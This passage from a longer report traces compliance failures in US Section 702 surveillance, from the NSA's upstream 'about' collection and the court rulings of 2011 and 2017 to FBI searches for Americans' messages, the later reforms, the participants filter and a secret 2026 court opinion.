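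That figure is a ceiling based on an assumption. The opinion relies mainly on it when it repeatedly states that the NSA acquired "tens of thousands" of wholly domestic messages a year. The NSA's own count supports only the 2,000 to 10,000. The difference had a limited effect on the ruling because Bates thought a single domestic message, which had at least mentioned a target's identifier, was reasonably likely to contain foreign intelligence. He was more troubled by messages that the NSA had collected only because they travelled with someone else's.

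The sample gave the court a measurement of what the equipment actually collected, which it had lacked in the earlier cases. The NSA did the measuring itself, and only after the court had threatened to withhold approval. About one transaction in 5,000 contained the kind of bundle that the NSA had never reported finding, and a similar check could have revealed this in 2008. But a sample could not permanently settle what the equipment collected, because internet companies kept changing how they sent data. Bates wrote that nobody could specify what it would collect in future.

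### Rules written for single messages

The government argued that the NSA did not acquire domestic messages intentionally, because its filters had failed. Bates rejected this because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA by then knew what it would collect. He still found the targeting procedures lawful. Under the statute, legality depended on what the NSA knew about each message at the time of collection, and the equipment could not determine where the senders and recipients of bundled messages were. The NSA knew that it would collect thousands of domestic messages, but not which ones. Bates wrote that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law while complying with its words.

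The minimization procedures handled bundles of messages less well, because most of their rules applied to a single "communication". Analysts had to decide whether each one they reviewed was domestic or foreign, whether it was to, from or about a target, and whether it contained foreign intelligence. The NSA had to destroy domestic communications promptly, with narrow exceptions. These rules were clear for a single email, but a bundle can be both foreign and domestic, and can contain one message about a target and twenty about someone's family.

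In August 2011 the government proposed a way to apply the rules to bundles. An analyst who wanted to use one message would check that message. If the analyst noticed a wholly domestic message anywhere in the bundle, the NSA would delete the whole bundle. Otherwise, the analyst would not have to do anything about the remaining messages. The bundle would stay in the database for at least five years without a label, and the next analyst to open it would have to start the review over.

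Bates found that this tended to "maximize" the keeping of irrelevant information about Americans, although the law required the NSA to minimize it. He doubted that analysts would spot domestic messages in their daily work, since NSA staff who were looking only for such messages had been unable to classify 224 bundles. He asked why the NSA could not label bundles, restrict them to specially trained analysts or delete them sooner. The government had conceded at the September hearing that labels would be better, but it had not yet studied whether they were feasible.

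Bates therefore ruled that the minimization procedures broke the statute's rules on keeping information, and that the targeting and minimization procedures together violated the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that the domestic messages were few compared with the 26.5 million transactions it collected upstream each year. Bates replied that tens of thousands of protected messages was a large number in absolute terms. He also did not accept that calling the collection incidental settled the matter, because earlier rulings had used that word for people who wrote to a target, and many of the people whose protected messages were collected had no contact with one.

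The ruling covered only bundles whose active user was not known to be a target. Bates approved everything else, including the phone collection, the messages from internet companies and the rules on sharing information outside the NSA. He gave the government thirty days to fix the fault or stop collecting those bundles. The collection had continued for the five months since the May letter because the earlier approvals stayed in force while the court extended its deadline.

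### The repair of October 2011

The government submitted new procedures on 31 October, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved them on 30 November. The NSA now had to put bundles whose active user was in the United States or in an unknown place into a restricted database. Only analysts with special training could open the database, and they could not move or use a bundle until they had established that it contained no wholly domestic message. Any bundle they moved out had to carry a permanent label. An analyst who wanted to use a message from any bundle, restricted or not, had to check and document where the people in the message were and whether it concerned a target. The NSA also had to delete upstream internet data two years after the certification expired, instead of five.

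The new procedures also banned searches of upstream internet data using Americans' identifiers. Until 2011, the NSA's procedures had effectively prohibited such searches in all Section 702 data. The government asked to lift that prohibition in April 2011, and in August it told the court that upstream data would remain off limits. Bates approved the change. Analysts, who had only needed to remember never to run such a search, now had to know which data a search tool would reach, because the search was allowed in other Section 702 data but still forbidden in upstream data.

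The NSA still held the data it had collected before the repair. Using that data risked breaking the criminal law on unauthorised surveillance, as with the internet records a year earlier. The government denied that the law applied, but in April 2012 it told the court that the NSA had decided to delete all the upstream data it could identify from before 31 October 2011. The NSA also told recipients of certain intelligence reports based on that data not to use them further without its permission.

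The fix came soon after the court ruled, but part of it never worked as described. At a hearing in October 2016, the court learned that no analyst had ever received the training needed to work with the restricted database. That may have protected Americans better than the approved plan, since nobody was entitled to read the bundles, but the review the court had approved was not taking place. From April 2015 to January 2016, an error may also have caused the NSA's systems to label some bundles as a target's own and leave them out of the restricted database. The government first estimated that this could have affected 1.3 per cent of upstream internet collection in that period, and later corrected the figure to 3.7 per cent.

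### The banned searches

The ban on searches failed more seriously. The NSA's inspector general examined searches from the first three months of 2015 that used the identifiers of Americans whom the government was targeting abroad under other parts of FISA. Some of these searches had run against upstream data. The NSA's compliance office looked at later periods and found more, and early results suggested that the problem was "widespread" in every period examined. Redactions hide the number of searches and analysts, but those numbers would be incomplete anyway because the reviews covered a limited set of identifiers and only some of the NSA's systems.

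The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had heard of some banned searches before, but not that there were so many. At a hearing on 4 October 2016 about that year's certifications and the agencies' compliance, the government did not mention the reviews. It told the court about them orally on 24 October and in writing on 26 October, the day the court's time to rule was due to run out. At a hearing that day, Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the earlier silence to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and said that the searches raised "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". She repeated both remarks in the court's opinion of 26 April 2017.

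The inspector general's report is dated 7 January 2016, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) statement *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, so the reporting lag was at least nine and a half months. ODNI also wrote that it and the Justice Department learned the additional information only in October, which would place most of the delay inside the NSA. At a later Senate hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley asked the NSA to explain the criticism, and Paul Morris, one of its senior lawyers, answered (emptywheel, *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations*).

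In the NSA's favour, its own staff discovered the searches, and nobody has shown that analysts meant to break the rule. The government mainly blamed human error but acknowledged that the design of its systems had contributed. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Collyer thought it would have been safer to make analysts choose to include it. The inspector general's next study, of early 2016, found substantially fewer banned searches.

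But the NSA could not say how far the problem extended, because its reviews had left out systems that did not connect to its tool for auditing searches. In March 2017, more than five years after the ban began, it was still trying to identify every system that stored upstream data and every tool that could search it. The court had approved the ban without a list of these systems and tools, which the NSA needed to enforce it reliably.

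In April 2017 the NSA reported, eleven months late, that it had mislabelled some upstream messages as coming from internet companies, which had probably exposed them to banned searches too. The government said the delay was partly due to its work on a remedy. Collyer found this unpersuasive because a preliminary notice is meant to tell the court while that work is still going on. She wrote that late notices came "too often", although she also thought the agencies generally found and corrected violations in good time.

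Her opinion also reports an error rate of about 85 per cent for searches that analysts made with one particular tool between November 2015 and May 2016, again using the identifiers of Americans targeted under other parts of FISA. These errors were violations of the separate rule that required prior approval for Americans' identifiers, so the figure is not the rate of banned upstream searches.

### The end of "about" collection

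Collyer extended the court's deadline to 31 January 2017 rather than reject the certifications. When the government asked to extend the deadline again, to 26 May, she extended it only to 28 April. As in 2011, the previous year's approval remained in force, so the delay put pressure on the government without interrupting its surveillance.

On 30 March the government proposed to end the collection that caused the problem instead of trying to enforce the ban. The NSA would stop collecting "about" messages and would take a bundle only when the target was the active user. If it collected anything else, it would have to destroy the material as soon as it recognized it and report a violation. It would also delete most of the upstream internet data it already held, which could take up to a year. The court approved the plan on 26 April, and the NSA (2017) announced the change two days later.

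The new procedures also lifted the ban on searching upstream data with Americans' identifiers. Collyer reasoned that the ban had existed because of the unrelated messages in bundles, and the NSA would no longer collect those. Analysts could now search new upstream data under the same rules as other Section 702 data. The new procedures therefore ended the violations partly by making the searches legal. They also gave more direct protection to people who had no contact with a target, because those people's privacy now depended mainly on what the equipment collected rather than on every analyst setting up every search correctly.

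The change also casts some doubt on what the court accepted in 2011. Bates had approved the broader collection partly because the government said it could not get some valuable messages any other way. Less than six years later, the NSA stopped collecting "about" messages after what ODNI called a considerable evaluation of the programme and the available technology. Perhaps the technology had changed, or perhaps the messages had never been worth as much as the government said. Collyer did not decide between these explanations, and wrote that she was questioning only the NSA's failure to follow the safeguards that came with the 2011 approval, not the approval itself.

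Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the decision "a sound response" to the programme's technical difficulties, according to The Washington Times (2017). Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union called it "at best a partial fix" in the ACLU's *NSA Ends Controversial Surveillance Practice*, because the government could still collect Americans' messages without a warrant. She also wanted Congress to ensure the practice never returned. The blog emptywheel criticised Collyer for deciding such a technical case without the outside help the law allowed her to seek.

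Because the NSA had stopped "about" collection voluntarily, it could have asked the court for permission to resume. When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it prohibited "about" collection but left the government a way to restart it. Virginia congressman Ben Cline's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-27* proposed deleting that exception in April 2024. Congress deleted it the same month in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), so the court could no longer approve "about" collection.

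## FBI searches for Americans' messages, 2016 to 2025

The NSA broke its rules mostly through equipment and databases that did not match what it had told the court. The FBI's main problem was how its employees applied a short written rule when they searched for Americans. The FBI receives data on only a small share of Section 702 targets, about 3.7 per cent in 2024, because each target must be relevant to an open FBI national security investigation. But it used to search that data for Americans far more often than the other agencies searched theirs. In 2022 it ran 119,383 US-person queries, while the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 4,684 US-person search terms. The query counts come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report that the board has not voted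 on.

### The query standard and how staff broke it

An FBI employee who wants to search raw Section 702 data must meet what the agencies call the query standard. Congress ordered the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, to review the FBI's record. The resulting report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), divides the standard into purpose (finding foreign intelligence), justification (specific facts that make the search likely to find some) and design (a term that does not bring up other material unnecessarily). Until 2024 the FBI, alone among the four agencies, could also search for evidence of ordinary crime.

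Staff have to apply this test to each search term separately. An analyst with a contact list from a terrorist's phone may have good reason to search for the numbers on it. But NSD's auditors found staff using a single reason to search for a whole group of people, such as checking for discrediting information, without considering whether the facts justified searching for each person. The auditors had found no significant problems in the first years of Section 702, but from about 2016 they found more and more improper searches. NSD attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard.

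The FBI's software let a user run many search terms at once with one justification, in a "batch job", so one bad judgement could produce thousands of violations. NSD found tens of thousands of improper queries from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, if two phone numbers in a batch of fifty fail the standard, all fifty queries count as violations. The totals therefore partly reflect batch size and overstate how many separate mistakes people made.

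Other employees searched Section 702 data without meaning to. The FBI's systems could search several databases at once, and these searches included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The FBI chose this default to make staff less likely to miss a threat. Judge Collyer had criticised a similar design at the NSA in April 2017, but the FBI kept its default until the summer of 2021.

In 2020 and 2021 NSD reported several searches involving domestic politics. FBI staff ran a batch job on people arrested during the civil unrest and protests of summer 2020, and others on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for members of Congress and for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In each case, NSD found that the staff lacked specific facts suggesting the search would retrieve foreign intelligence or evidence of a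 crime. This is not a finding of political spying, but Congress had passed FISA in 1978 partly to prevent surveillance powers from being used on people because of their politics.

### The 2018 ruling and the 2019 appeal

In January 2018 Congress required each agency to submit separate querying procedures to the FISC and to record every US-person search term. The FBI proposed to record all its search terms without marking which ones belonged to Americans. According to *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019), the government argued that the law did not require separate records and that Congress had excused the FBI from counting these terms for public statistics. It also warned that staff would have to research each person's nationality, which would take time from investigations and discourage them from searching. The court replied that the records were also meant to help overseers,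 and that it could not set aside the statute just because compliance was inconvenient.

The court's second objection concerned the searches themselves. It found that the FBI and NSD had no common understanding of what the query standard required. Unlike the other three agencies, the FBI did not make staff write down why a US-person query was likely to find foreign intelligence, so auditors often had little to check. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff were applying them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It favoured the amici's proposal that staff record their reasons in writing.

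The government had offered a smaller change, under which an FBI lawyer would approve certain batch searches before anyone read the results. Benger and colleagues explain that the court thought the exceptions gave staff too much freedom to search without approval. The 2019 appeal settled only the record-keeping question, but the government adopted both changes. The FISC approved the new procedures that September.

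### The reforms, 2019 to 2024

| Date | Change | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff mark US-person terms and give a reason before reading the contents of messages | FISC ruling |
| June and August 2021 | Searches exclude Section 702 data unless the user opts in | Justice Department leaders |
| June 2021 | A lawyer approves each batch job of 100 or more queries in advance | FBI |
| Autumn 2021 | Staff write the reason in their own words | FISC criticism |
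| March 2022 | Senior officials or lawyers approve searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures | Justice Department leaders |
| June 2023 | Repeated negligence brings escalating penalties | FBI, after questions from Congress |
| September 2023 | A lawyer approves every batch job, and staff write the reason before they search | FBI |
| April 2024 | A supervisor or lawyer approves every US-person query, and the Justice Department audits each one within 180 days | Congress |

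The FBI took three attempts to get right its requirement that staff give a reason. In 2019 it let them choose one from a menu of common situations. In September 2021 the FISC doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient", and described the FBI's querying problems as "substantial and persistent". The FBI then made staff write an explanation before they opened the contents. NSD found people using workarounds to read the contents without writing anything, so in 2023 the FBI required the explanation before the search instead.

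Under the discipline policy, an employee who negligently runs an improper search loses access to FISA data until completing retraining. After a second case within two years, a lawyer must also approve all the employee's searches for two weeks to a year. After a third, a senior official decides whether the employee should have access. The FBI refers suspected reckless or deliberate misuse to its Inspection Division.

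In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) turned much of this policy into law and added the requirement in the last row of the table. The FBI went further than Congress required by letting only lawyers approve searches for Americans. Each of these searches therefore needed approval from inside the FBI, while the court continued to approve only the procedures.

From 2018, Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security. By September 2023, the FBI had never applied for one, although the government had reported several cases in which it should have. The government also told the FISC that the FBI had run no US-person queries solely for evidence of crime in three months, which the court found hard to believe. As with the NSA's phone records, judicial approval could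 protect people only if staff recognised that a search required it.

RISAA replaced the court order with a ban on searching solely for evidence of crime. The ban has exceptions for threats to life and for litigation, including the government's duty to disclose evidence to defendants. The exceptions still cover many searches. The FBI ran 1,081 crime-only queries with US-person terms in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, though that count may include repeats.

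### Error rates and why they differ

The first five rates below come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, which did not include the underlying numbers for the earliest three. The remaining three rates come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General and cover searches after RISAA.

| Searches that NSD checked | Number checked | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
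| Reviews in the April 2023 opinion | Not given | Not given | 1.8% |
| Reviews in the April 2024 opinion | Not given | Not given | 4.2% |
| Reviews in the September 2024 opinion | Not given | Not given | 1.1% |
| Reviews of 17 field divisions in the March 2025 opinion | 19,364 | 171 | 0.9% |
| Audit of US-person queries in the March 2025 opinion | 4,732 | 31 | 0.7% |
| US-person queries, April 2024 to April 2025, against the query standard | 9,089 | 68 | 0.7% |
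| The same queries, against all the querying rules | 9,089 | 127 | 1.4% |
| Queries labelled as foreign, in 19 office reviews, against all the querying rules | 10,667 | 149 | 1.4% |

Some of the differences come from what counts as a failure. If an agent has good reason to search for an American but forgets to get a lawyer's approval, the search meets the query standard but breaks the procedures. It is therefore counted among the 127 failures and not the 68. The board's staff report gives the overall compliance rate for these queries as 98.66 per cent, but the Inspector General's counts give 98.60 per cent.

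NSD's field reviews usually cover 20 to 30 offices for short periods, so including one office or one person can change the result. In the March 2025 figures, a single division accounted for 2 per cent of the searches and more than a quarter of the failures. From December 2023 to May 2024, the FBI's rate of violations of any querying rule was 5.29 per cent. Without one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, it would have been 1.61 per cent.

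The court's rates are therefore a poor guide to the trend. They rose from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent after most of the reforms had begun, then fell. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives a steadier series, in which the share of reviewed queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and less than 1 per cent in the year after RISAA. These figures also come partly from samples, but the fall is large enough to suggest real improvement. The full audit of US-person queries should make later comparisons more reliable because it does not depend on which offices NSD visits.

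That audit still covers only the searches that staff label as involving Americans. In 2021 NSD found more than 60,000 labelling errors, and in over 90 per cent of them staff had labelled a search for an American as foreign. After RISAA it sampled searches labelled as foreign and found 66 such errors, about 0.6 per cent of the sample. One person following outdated guidance had made 37 of them. Estimating from that rate how many searches for Americans the full audit misses would require the total number of searches labelled as foreign. NSD also has no direct access to the FBI's search systems. It works from the FBI's logs, which left out searches that staff made through a filter in the main system.

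The mistakes changed too. Of the 68 US-person queries that failed the standard, 37 contained typing errors. In 13 others, the employee searched more widely than the lawyer had approved, usually by leaving out a limit such as a type of case. The central problem before 2022 had been employees searching without enough facts to justify it, but only 18 of the 68 queries failed for that reason.

### Which reforms worked

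The DOJ Office of the Inspector General published its assessment in October 2025. The office interviewed 26 people and relied on NSD's decisions about which searches were improper, without checking individual searches itself. It did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because the FBI had made so many within a few years.

Its firmest conclusions concern changes to the software's defaults and to who could run large searches. It found that excluding Section 702 data by default had a "major impact" because this eliminated most accidental searches. Requiring lawyers to approve batch jobs also appears to have solved the problem with them. NSD reviews every batch job and had found only two queries that failed the standard since the FBI extended the approval requirement to all batches in September 2023.

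The size of the first effect is harder to establish. The FBI ran 3,171,012 US-person queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, after it changed the default. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board attributes almost all the queries in the first half to several huge batches run by one employee, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. It is fairer to leave that year out and compare the years on either side. US-person queries fell 86 per cent, from 852,894 in the year to November 2020 to 119,383 in the year to November 2022. Even that fall combines the effects of the new default and the first rule on batch jobs.

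The office was more cautious about the other reforms. It thought written reasons had probably helped by making people consider the standard before they searched and by giving auditors something to check. NSD believed approval of every US-person query had also contributed, and most of the remaining failures happened when someone ran an approved search incorrectly. Training had probably also helped. NSD officials said the ban on crime-only searches had effectively ended that kind of violation. The office could not tell whether a 2023 rule requiring field office leaders to hold regular compliance meetings had any effect.

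NSD found no search about a politician, journalist or religious figure that failed the standard in the year after RISAA, although nine sensitive searches lacked the required approval. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, said he had turned down several requests, some because of how the search would look and some because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. The FBI keeps no record of refusals. The office recommended that it start one and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI declined, saying this would take resources without further protecting Americans' privacy.

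The office thought the discipline policy had probably improved compliance too, but penalties were rare. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. One of the six employees had labelled an American as foreign to see the results without writing a reason. The FBI sent one other employee to the Inspection Division over searches about journalists. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, all the improper searches in that period were related to FBI investigations. This supports the government's view that most of the violations were mistakes made during real work.

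The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches for Americans' messages. But it had studied only one year under the new law, RISAA, and declined to say the problem was "entirely in the past". The FBI's internal audit office, which also checked every US-person query, had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told its staff that the office would move into another division and lose its senior post, and its head resigned the next month. RISAA's audit requirement was due to expire by 20 April 2026, so the Inspector General's office recommended that NSD keep checking every US-person query whether or not the law required it.

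### Searches that staff no longer run

The FBI ran 57,094 US-person queries in the year to November 2023, 5,518 in the next year and 7,413 in the year to November 2025. These totals count each search term once, whereas the audit's 9,089 includes repeats. The lower volume helps explain why the new controls are workable. At 9,089 searches a year, the FBI's lawyers have about 25 to approve each day, compared with about 8,000 at the 2021 rate.

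The drop in the number of searches did more than the lower error rate to reduce improper searches for Americans. Between 2022 and the year after RISAA, the number of US-person queries fell by about 95 per cent, while the share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell by roughly three-quarters. The comparison is rough because the 2022 rate comes from samples that included searches for foreigners. In April 2024 the FISC said that the drop in queries alone made the FBI's practices less intrusive.

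Several officials at the FBI and NSD worry that the decline has gone too far, and that staff are avoiding searches that could reveal a threat. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the forms, repeated questions from auditors and fear of punishment for honest mistakes discouraged staff from searching. Some staff call losing their access "FISA jail". Many searches find nothing, which makes the effort seem less worthwhile. The government gave a similar warning in 2018, when it opposed separate records of US-person terms.

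The evidence for this reluctance is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard that colleagues were. Neither the FBI nor NSD has studied why the number of searches fell. One medium-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Staff there said the lawyers could manage the work and agents liked having a record to protect them if someone later questioned a search.

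Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board say that US-person queries have helped to stop threats to life and critical infrastructure since 2023, so failing to run useful searches could cause harm. An audit can count improper searches, but not useful ones that nobody ran. The Justice Department also told the board of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff now read through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. This is slower, and the query audits would miss it because it involves no search term.

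## Search filters and other software that broke approved rules unnoticed

Besides reading messages by hand, FBI staff could use a tool called the participants filter to look at an American's communications without leaving a query in the logs. The filter had been part of the FBI's main system for Section 702 data since 2014. It ran searches, but the FBI did not treat it as a search tool, so staff could use it without following the rules on searching for Americans. NSD did not learn of the filter until about August 2024.

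### The participants filter

A user selected an FBI case number or a target's account, such as an email address, through a menu or search bar. The system then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target. The user could pick one and read that person's messages. At least in the menu version, the list also showed how often each participant appeared in the results, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion.

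NSD concluded that the participants filter ran a new search, so each use was a query under the approved rules, though most people would think of it as narrowing down results. Some ways of narrowing results do not count as queries. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted that the FBI's internal audit office classes sorting, "certain filtering" and searching within results as actions that follow a query. The difference is what the computer does after the click. A program might hide the results that the user doesn't want, or it might go back to the stored data and run a new search with the chosen person's account as the search term. The user would probably see much the same thing on the screen either way.

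NSD took about six months to reach that conclusion. Its lawyers noticed the filter while watching FBI staff use the system, as they sometimes do during office reviews and training sessions. They promptly told the court, then studied the tool with help from the FBI's technical staff and lawyers and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The filter stayed on in the meantime. NSD reported its conclusion to the court on 7 February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off later that month.

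The FBI had built many of its recent reforms into the screens that staff used for ordinary searches. Before a search for an American, for example, the software prompted the user for a written reason. The filter produced no such prompts, so a user who picked an American from the list had probably run a search without the required approval, written reason or record.

None of these requirements existed when the FBI introduced the filter in 2014, and FISA did not yet define a query. As the rules became stricter from 2018, the same filter broke more of them. The reforms depended on someone knowing every way the system could run a search, and nobody had checked the filter against the new rules.

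Nobody can now count how often staff used the tool, because the system kept no record of each use. NSD therefore could not check whether past uses met the query standard. It recognised that some might have concerned politicians, journalists or religious figures, or might have been solely for evidence of crime, but it found no indication that any did. That is only mildly reassuring, since without a log there would be little for an investigator to find.

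In March 2025 the FBI promised that if it decided to bring the filter back, it would notify the court and explain how it would follow the rules. It then rebuilt the tool so that the system records each use as a query and shows the usual prompts. Later that year NSD judged the rebuilt filter lawful, the FBI switched it on again, and NSD told the court at around the same time. On both occasions the Justice Department was the first to judge whether the software fitted the approved rules, and the court heard about it from the department.

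### How much harm the filter did

Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in a 2026 report, which the board has not voted on, that the risk to privacy was probably minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter returned only messages that the user's first search had already returned, so anyone entitled to read the whole set could have found them by scrolling. NSD reasoned similarly that if the first search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches probably met the query standard too. The board's staff also thought it a good sign that NSD had raised the issue with the court.

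This argument is good on what the filter exposed but weaker on the rules for Americans, which treat looking for a particular American as an intrusion in itself, even in data the government already holds. The FISC explained in its March 2025 opinion that a search for an American usually reflects an interest in someone "who necessarily was not a target" of the original surveillance. An FBI employee could search for a foreign target without a lawyer's approval, then use the filter to pick out one American among the target's contacts. Congress wanted a reason, an approval and a record for that second step.

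The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, wants the FBI to need a court order before reading Americans' messages. Its *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls the use of the filter an "evasion" of RISAA, describes the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 as "likely unknowable", and argues against taking the reported improvement in compliance at face value.

The known facts do not support the intent that "evasion" suggests. The filter was about ten years old when Congress passed RISAA, and NSD describes a tool that nobody had recognised as a search. The centre is right about the count, though, because the published figure of 5,518 searches for Americans in the year to November 2024 cannot include searches that the system never recorded. Figures for earlier years have the same gap.

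The filter's effect on the trend is less clear. It existed throughout the years when recorded searches fell from hundreds of thousands to a few thousand, so it could explain part of the fall only if staff came to use it more. They had some reason to do so after April 2024, when an ordinary search for an American began to require a form and a lawyer's approval, while the filter still required neither. But there is no evidence that they did, and there would have to be very many unrecorded searches to offset so large a fall.

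Unrecorded searches could distort the compliance rate more. In the year after RISAA, NSD found 127 violations of the querying rules among 9,089 recorded searches for Americans, or 1.4 per cent. Nobody can say how many times staff also used the filter on Americans before the FBI switched it off. If they did so 1,000 times, nearly all those searches would have lacked the required approval and record, and counting them would raise the violation rate to about 11 per cent. The separate rate for the query standard, 0.7 per cent, would probably change much less, since NSD thinks most filtered searches would have met that standard. The published rates are still useful for judging the searches NSD could see, but they do not cover everything staff did.

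Counting the filter also makes comparisons with later years harder. Recorded searches for Americans rose by about a third in the year to November 2025, and some of that increase may be filter use that the FBI had not recorded before. The same could be true of "sensitive" searches, those about politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups, which rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. In a letter to colleagues dated 13 April, Senator Wyden (2026) called the rise in sensitive searches "a blaring alarm warning of abuses" and complained that the FBI had refused to explain it. The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied the cause, but that the likely reasons were operational need and employees' growing familiarity with the approval rules. Without separate figures for the filter, outsiders cannot tell how much of either increase reflects a change in what staff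 did.

### Automatic markings, NSA search terms and a coding error

The approved rules set out what staff had to do before a query, but they did not list the software functions that ran queries. Somebody had to match the rules to the functions, and nobody had done this for the participants filter. The FISC's March 2025 opinion describes similar gaps in other software.

The FBI's automatic deletion software could keep messages past the five-year limit on raw data even though nobody had reviewed them. The limit covers only unreviewed data, and the software could treat any item with a marking as reviewed, whatever the marking was for. Standing alerts in the system added markings automatically, so an item could count as reviewed when only a program had marked it. One alert, "Mark Empty Products", labelled items that had no content, which helped staff manage their work.

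Some of the items marked as empty had content. An email with no text in its body still has information in its header, and when chat services changed their formats, the system marked some real chats as blank. The FBI had switched the alert off by 22 October 2024. It could not distinguish automatic markings from those that staff had added, so it does not know how much it kept too long. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small because items marked as empty would contain little. That inference is sensible, but nobody measured the effect. The court also noted that these alerts might themselves have run queries.

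The NSA's case involved search terms that it had chosen under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order under which it collects much of its foreign intelligence without going to the FISC. An NSA system could automatically search Section 702 data for email addresses and other identifiers that the agency was monitoring under the order. Nobody confirmed that these searches met the Section 702 query standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, as any information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreigners, so an identifier acceptable under the order might not justify a search under FISA.

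In September 2024 the court called the government's response on this issue "insufficient" and told it to address whether the NSA could suspend the searches if the investigation was still open at the next report. The government replied on 1 October that it was still comparing the two definitions, and that suspension "would significantly degrade" the NSA's ability to produce complete intelligence reports. On 27 December the government concluded that the searches were lawful. It conceded that the order's definition was broader than FISA's, but argued that other executive branch policies kept the NSA's collection within FISA's definition.

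The judge found this incompletely supported. In March 2025 he asked such basic questions as whether the search terms could include Americans' identifiers. He also asked how the policies ensured that a search met all three parts of the query standard (purpose, justification and design), since the government's argument had covered only purpose. He did not order the NSA to stop. The FBI's filter had likewise stayed on during NSD's six-month study. In both cases, the agency could keep using the software while lawyers worked out whether it broke the rules, and the messages of the people it searched for remained exposed.

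In all these cases the rule was sound, but the people who wrote it had not considered that a filter could run a search, or that an automatic label could pass for a human review. The NSA had made a similar mistake in 2006 with its alert list, which compared phone numbers with new records before those records reached the archive that the rules protected.

The largest failure in the opinion, by volume, had a simpler cause, a coding error in a November 2020 FBI software update. The error stopped the system from automatically deleting emails and chats without attachments, and the FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long. Some came from six Section 702 certifications of 2015 and 2016, and the rest from traditional FISA surveillance and searches. Testing whether the system had deleted old emails might have helped, but better definitions would not have, because the rule was clear and everybody agreed on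 what the software should do.

Most of those items probably went unread. FBI staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date, or about one in 555, and the FBI shared information from the overdue material 193 times. The government did not say how many of the opened items came from Section 702. By December 2024 the FBI had deleted all but 380 items, which it still held because of litigation or because it was recalling reports that used them. The court ordered an update by May 2025, and every 90 days after that if the work was unfinished. Unlike the filter, this error left records that the FBI could use to work out the damage.

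The FBI's main system is old, which makes such faults harder to find and fix. Employees described it to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General as "antiquated" and "brittle", and said that some users had trouble finding or understanding its features. Several FBI and NSD witnesses wanted a test version for exploring those features, practising searches and looking for functions that might break the rules, without touching real data, but the system is too limited to support one. The FBI plans to replace the system but has no precise date. ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce almost real-time compliance monitoring within a year.

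### The secret opinion of March 2026

The next yearly review apparently found more tools of this kind. The FISC's opinion is still secret, so the evidence about its findings comes far more from journalists and senators than from official documents.

The most useful public document is a short letter from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. It appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. Cotton and Warner confirmed that the court issued an opinion and order on 17 March 2026, that the Justice Department delivered them to Congress in April, and that officials were reviewing the opinion for release. They did not describe the court's findings.

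The New York Times and The Washington Post reported on the opinion in April. According to the Brennan Center's summary of their articles, the FBI had been using another filter, similar to the one it had switched off, without following RISAA's requirements. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. *Senators* (2026), on the website VPNLab.io, says WIRED reported in October that the court had objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records, but had still approved another year of surveillance.

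Wyden, who sits on the intelligence committee, wrote in his April letter that the court had found "major compliance problems" directly related to Americans' constitutional rights, and that the administration had not fixed them and was considering an appeal. In a 3 June letter, Wyden (2026) said the opinion described "serious abuses" and directed senators to a classified letter with the details. He has access to classified information, but he is also a longtime critic of the law. "Abuses" is his word, and the public cannot yet check whether the court described deliberate misuse or more software that nobody had categorized correctly.

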